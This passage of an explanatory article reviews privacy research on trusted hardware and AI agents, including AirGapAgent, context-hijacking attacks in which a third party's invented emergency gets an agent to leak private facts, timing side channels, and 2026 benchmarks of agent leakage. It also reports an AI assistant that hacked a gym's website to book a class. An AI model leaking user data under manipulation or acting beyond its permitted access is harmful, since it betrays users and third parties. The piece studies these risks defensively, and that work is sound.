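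The protection is still valuable. An employee with administrator access can no longer simply open a file, and neither can a hacker who breaks in over the network. Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims fail only if the hardware has a flaw and somebody on the operator's side exploits it. Lagzdin and Ramage's statement that the TEE is "inaccessible to Google" is therefore too strong if it means the company as a whole. Google could probably get in by deliberately attacking its own machines, but the people involved would know that they were breaking a public promise.

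In 2024, Eichner and colleagues suggested adding cryptography to reduce reliance on the hardware. Gascón and Raykova announced such a system in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), where they thank Ramage, who is not an author, for his leadership. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages together without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold information that can unlock only the noisy total. The code still runs in a TEE, which proves that the server follows the protocol, but individual answers stay encrypted even there, so someone who broke into the TEE could not read them.

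The first planned use is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. Its engineers want to know how well its detectors work on real phones. The method suits that purpose because it computes sums. Gascón and Raykova are still looking for ways to extend it to other computations. The method would not protect Recorder's transcripts, since Gemma has to process the text before anything can be added up. The analysis of generative AI, one of the main reasons for the new design, therefore still depends on the hardware alone to keep the text secret.

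### What outsiders still cannot see

The access policy for Recorder's type of analysis need not include the question put to Gemma, because the privacy guarantee holds for any question. Someone who checks only the policy can confirm how anonymous the totals are without learning what Google is counting, although Google has published the configuration it uses. The 2026 training system applies the same reasoning to code. Google Research lets developers keep part of a training program secret, as long as that part handles each user's data separately and the published part adds the noise afterwards.

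Eichner and colleagues defend this as a practical compromise because some teams will not publish their code, and requiring it might keep them from using the system. Their position is mathematically sound except for side channels, an exception Google Research itself mentions. Secret code could be written to leak information, for instance by running slowly whenever it encounters a certain word, and auditors could not read the code to find this. In a related test, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues showed that a custom program inside a TEE could pass data to the machine's operator in much this way.

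The secrecy also fits poorly with the 2024 definition, under which people should control which programs may process their data. They can still refuse to take part, but it is hard to exercise much control over a program whose purpose is secret. Daly and colleagues hoped that users would eventually be able to read a plain summary of the purpose of every computation that had used their data.

The new system has not yet solved the problem of model size either. The largest model that Google had trained on it by September 2026 had 10 million parameters, no more than phones could already handle. Gemma is 400 times larger, but in Recorder it only processes transcripts and is not trained on them. So far, the move to generative AI has meant studying how people use generative features, not training the models behind them on private data. Google Research expects much larger models to need graphics processors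 (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, inside the protected area. Cheu and colleagues were already adapting the analytics system to Nvidia's H100 GPU. But the security of Nvidia's protected mode depends on the main processor's TEE, and the TEE.fail attack defeated that mode's attestation too.

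## AI agents and the choice of what to disclose

Combining many people's answers and adding noise to the total protects each person, but it doesn't help someone who asks an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and personal data to carry out tasks) to book a doctor's appointment. The clinic needs the patient's real name, a working phone number and some description of the problem. If the agent added noise to these details, the booking would fail. Ramage's 2019 goal of learning only common patterns gives no guidance here, because the agent has to disclose facts about one person, and what matters is which facts it discloses and to whom.

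Ramage had already worked on part of this problem. Google Research lists him among the contributors to *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (2020), which dropped the usual assumption that all data is equally sensitive and found that a system could then reach the same accuracy with fewer samples. That method still added noise, but from 2024 he and his co-authors turned to data that has to be shared unaltered.

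### Contextual integrity

*Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), a paper with Ramage as last author, takes its definition of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her theory of contextual integrity, information flows properly when it follows the norms of its setting. Five parameters describe a flow, and changing any one of them can turn a proper disclosure into a violation.

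| Parameter | Booking the doctor's visit | A change that would probably break the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The symptoms are a neighbor's |
| Sender | The patient's agent | A colleague who overheard a phone call |
| Recipient | The clinic | The patient's employer |
| Type of information | Symptoms | Religious beliefs |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for treatment | The clinic may sell the information |

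A list of secrets is therefore not enough. A personal agent can refuse every request for a password, but it has to give medical details to the doctor and withhold them from the restaurant. Fixed access rules could in principle cover this, but somebody would have to write one for every combination of task and data, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider unworkable.

The theory does not supply the norms. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call defining them an open problem and instead use short instructions, mainly "Share information necessary to achieve the goal", which is close to ordinary data minimization. Their formal model also keeps the condition of transfer constant because the agent only answers requests, so it leaves out what the clinic does with the information afterwards.

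### Two models with a gap between them

The simplest agent is a single language model that has all the user's data and an instruction to protect it. The same model reads messages from third parties, such as a clinic, restaurant or shop. A dishonest third party can exploit this by attaching an invented story to its question, such as an emergency, in which sharing the information would be right. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this context hijacking and compare it to phishing. Training the model to resist it is hard because in some situations the agent really should share the information.

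Their alternative, AirGapAgent, divides the work between two models:

selection = M(task, all data)

answer = A(question, task, selection)

Before the agent contacts a third party, a separate component reads the user's request and selects the facts the task needs. The agent can use only those facts when it talks to the third party. The third party's questions reach only the agent, so even a persuasive story cannot add to the selection. If a third party such as a clinic has a good reason to ask for something else, the agent can refer the request to the user.

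To test this, the researchers had Google's Gemini Ultra model invent 20 people with 26 facts each, from medications to favorite food. They wrote eight tasks, including a doctor's appointment, a restaurant booking and a request for film ideas. A simulated third party then asked for every fact in every task, which makes 4,160 questions, once plainly and once with a manipulative story. Gemini Ultra also labelled which facts were appropriate to share, and the researchers checked its labels. With Gemini Ultra as the agent and multiple-choice questions, the results were as follows:

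| Agent | Third party | Private facts protected | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Asks plainly | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary | Manipulates | 33.1% | 98.0% |
| AirGapAgent | Asks plainly | 96.8% | 83.9% |
| AirGapAgent | Manipulates | 93.2% | 90.3% |

The paper's summary gives more favorable figures, a fall from 94% to 45% for the ordinary agent and 97% for AirGapAgent, but these come from an easier subset of facts and tasks. On that subset, manipulation reduced an ordinary GPT-4 agent's protection from 94% to 31%, while AirGapAgent with GPT-4 kept 87%. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the percentages don't show how easily someone could manipulate a current agent. The paper's first author, who now spells his name Bagdasarian, reports that OpenAI has confirmed the attack, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud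 Gemini Enterprise*.

AirGapAgent protected more private information than the ordinary agent, even when the third party asked plainly. One likely reason is that both models now have to make a mistake before a private fact gets out. But AirGapAgent also withheld about one in six needed facts, twice as many as the ordinary agent. The clinic would then have to call the patient, or the agent would have to interrupt the user to ask.

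### What the gap guarantees

The second model cannot leak a fact it never received, however easily it can be manipulated. This is the closest Ramage's work on agents comes to ruling out misuse by design. The guarantee does not cover whether the first model selected the right facts.

That selection depends heavily on how well the user describes the task. When the researchers told AirGapAgent only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6% even without an attack. For film ideas it fell from 96% to 50%. This drop is more worrying than the few points AirGapAgent lost to the attack, because people often give assistants vague instructions.

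It is also unclear whose norms the agent was following. When the researchers repeated the labelling 25 times, only one of Gemini Ultra's 208 labels ever changed. But it also labelled vacation preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer needs certainty when scheduling shifts. The protection rate of 97% measures agreement with Gemini's labels, which may differ from what patients or clinics would expect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini-based agents had an advantage in this test.

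A withheld fact may still be easy to guess. An email address often contains its owner's name, and a name suggests a gender. In the manipulated test, the first model never shared whether someone had a pet, yet the second model properly refused only 30% of open-ended questions about pets. An invented answer reveals nothing, but it could still cause trouble for the user.

The most serious limitation is that AirGapAgent's guarantee assumes the user's own data contains nothing an attacker wrote. That was true of the test's neat lists of facts, but it is not true of an inbox, because anybody can send an email. If a hostile email could influence what the first model selects, the gap would not protect against that attack.

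### A language model as the trusted go-between

In AirGapAgent one side has secrets and the other asks questions. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, considered cases where both sides have secrets and need an answer that depends on all of them. (The paper lists its authors in reverse alphabetical order, so Ramage's second place is no guide to his share of the work.)

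Suppose two research groups want to know whether they are working on the same problem, but neither wants to reveal its plans. In a small field, senior researchers who know each other might settle this by phone. Shumailov and colleagues propose giving both lists of projects to a language model inside a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware Google uses for Recorder. The groups first agree on the model, its instructions, the input format and the permitted outputs, which here are only "yes" and "no". The model must keep nothing after answering and have no other way to send or receive data, and both groups must be able to verify all of this.

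The limit on outputs is useful even if the model performs poorly. Leaving aside side channels such as timing, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a single answer cannot reveal a research plan. But twenty answers can single out one of about a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the groups would also need to limit the number of questions, much as a privacy budget limits repeated counts.

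The cryptographic alternative is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result from their combined data while revealing nothing except that result. Its security is proved, usually by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. But it needs an exact definition of what to compute, and nobody has one for "these projects overlap". A language model can still try to judge whether they do. The groups then have no proof that the answer is correct, and their privacy depends on the model's environment working as intended. Shumailov and colleagues call these guarantees heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones, and they think some of the weakness is unavoidable because ordinary language is imprecise.

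Their test illustrates the problem. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check proposed three-color colorings of 1,000 random networks, in which connected points must have different colors. It was right 35% of the time and recognized 14% of the valid colorings. It succeeded more often at writing a program to do the check. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even then, and conventional software solves this task perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would compare research plans. Still, the model followed a strict answer format and was usually wrong, and no limit on its outputs would have prevented those errors.

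Shumailov and colleagues also suggest a use relevant to Google's own servers, where developers may keep part of a training program secret. A public model could be run inside the protected hardware to check whether the secret code breaks any of the user's conditions. They call this a "soft guarantee". It would be better than no inspection, but a developer who wanted to hide something could test the code on a copy of the same model and revise it until it passed.

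### The 2026 workshop report

In October 2026, Google Research published the report of a workshop on the privacy and security of AI agents, with Ramage and Nissenbaum among its authors. Its thesis, stated in the abstract on Google Research's site, is that agents' "behaviors should comply with societal norms and expectations". PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, gives a detailed account in *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026). The workshop took place in New York in November 2025. The 116-page report has 66 authors and describes 51 open problems, but contains no new experiments.

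The main change from the 2024 paper is that the norms now cover everything an agent does, including actions that disclose nothing. One of the report's examples is an AI assistant in Australia that hacked a gym's website in August 2026 to book its user an exercise class. It was trying to do what the user had asked, and no attacker was involved.

The contributors want defenses in the model, in the software around it and in the agent's dealings with its user, and each has unsolved difficulties. A model receives both instructions and data as text, so it can mistake one for the other. Still, an agent shouldn't ignore every instruction from outsiders. If a notice on a children's website asks visitors not to swear, the agent should comply. The model therefore has to judge whether following an instruction suits the situation, which is much harder than checking who gave it.

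An agent plans as it goes, so engineers cannot test a fixed sequence of steps in advance. The report proposes that the surrounding software include a policy engine, which examines each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai had worked out a similar design in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), without Ramage. According to UMass, Google Cloud now uses that design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform to compare an agent's proposed steps with the user's intent and with rules in plain language. Software can guarantee that every step is checked, but the check still depends on interpreting the rules correctly, and a mistake can let the wrong step through.

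Asking the user can lead to what the report calls confirmation fatigue, in which people who face too many requests are likely to approve them without much thought. Agents already rely heavily on people to approve risky actions, and the requests multiply when agents delegate work to other agents. Confirmation fatigue also weakens AirGapAgent's fallback, because a third party that cannot get a fact from the second model can try to mislead a tired user into releasing it.

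### How well agents judged in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested agents' judgment when nobody was trying to trick them. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated set of apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each task required the agent to share some items and withhold others. Twelve of the 15 leaked something in more than half of the tasks, and the average was 68%.

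In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send someone called Nora a quick message with what remained. It sent all 12 items, including the vet and the dry cleaner. Yet it was the most careful of the 15 agents, leaking in 14% of the tasks it attempted in the main test. Being good at tasks evidently does not make an agent discreet, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including everything the task required but leaked in 98% of the tasks it attempted.

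These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych generated the tasks with a search program that favored situations in which other agents had leaked information. They advise readers to use the figures only to compare agents. That comparison is still informative because all the agents faced the same tasks.

The most encouraging result came when Goel and Gurevych told three of the agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything. Leaks fell from 52% to 16% of attempted tasks on average, and the share of tasks in which the agents included everything necessary rose from 63% to 86%. So the models could apply contextual integrity better than they did by default. A separate model that censored finished messages also reduced leaks, but the share of messages that still contained everything necessary fell to 23%, because the censor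 had no information about the task and cut too much. AirGapAgent had trouble for a similar reason when its task description was vague.

AirGapAgent's guarantee would have made little difference to the message to Nora, because no one was manipulating the agent. AirGapAgent's first model would still have had to judge which of the 12 items Nora should see, and the agent got that judgment wrong.

In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) looked at every step of a task instead of only the final message. They ran seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, on 62 tasks for a fictional user called Emma. Depending on the model, the final output leaked private information in 24% to 40% of tasks, but information flowed improperly at some point in 82% to 94%. Most of these violations came from Emma's own instructions, which contained more than the agent needed, and from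 tools that returned too much. For example, when Emma asked the agent to tell her manager she was sick, its searches brought back fertility appointments and emails about IVF.

Whether that is a violation depends on whether the agent counts as a recipient. If the agent is an extension of Emma, no violation occurs until it sends a message. If it runs on a company's servers, the company may have just received her fertility records. Ramage and co-authors define data minimization by what each party can see, so they should count an agent in the cloud as a recipient. AirGapAgent would do badly by that standard, because its first model reads all of the user's data. The design protects the user from the clinic but not from whoever runs the agent. To protect against both, the first model would have to run on the user's own device or inside protected hardware.

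Even then, the company that supplies the agent would choose its default instructions. According to PrivaCI, participants in a 2026 symposium on contextual integrity suggested that agents may need new ways to evaluate conflicts between users' interests and organizations' incentives. A company that earns money from shops, for instance, might prefer an agent that tells shops a little more than its user would like. Separating the two models would not prevent this, because the company could write that preference into the first model's instructions.
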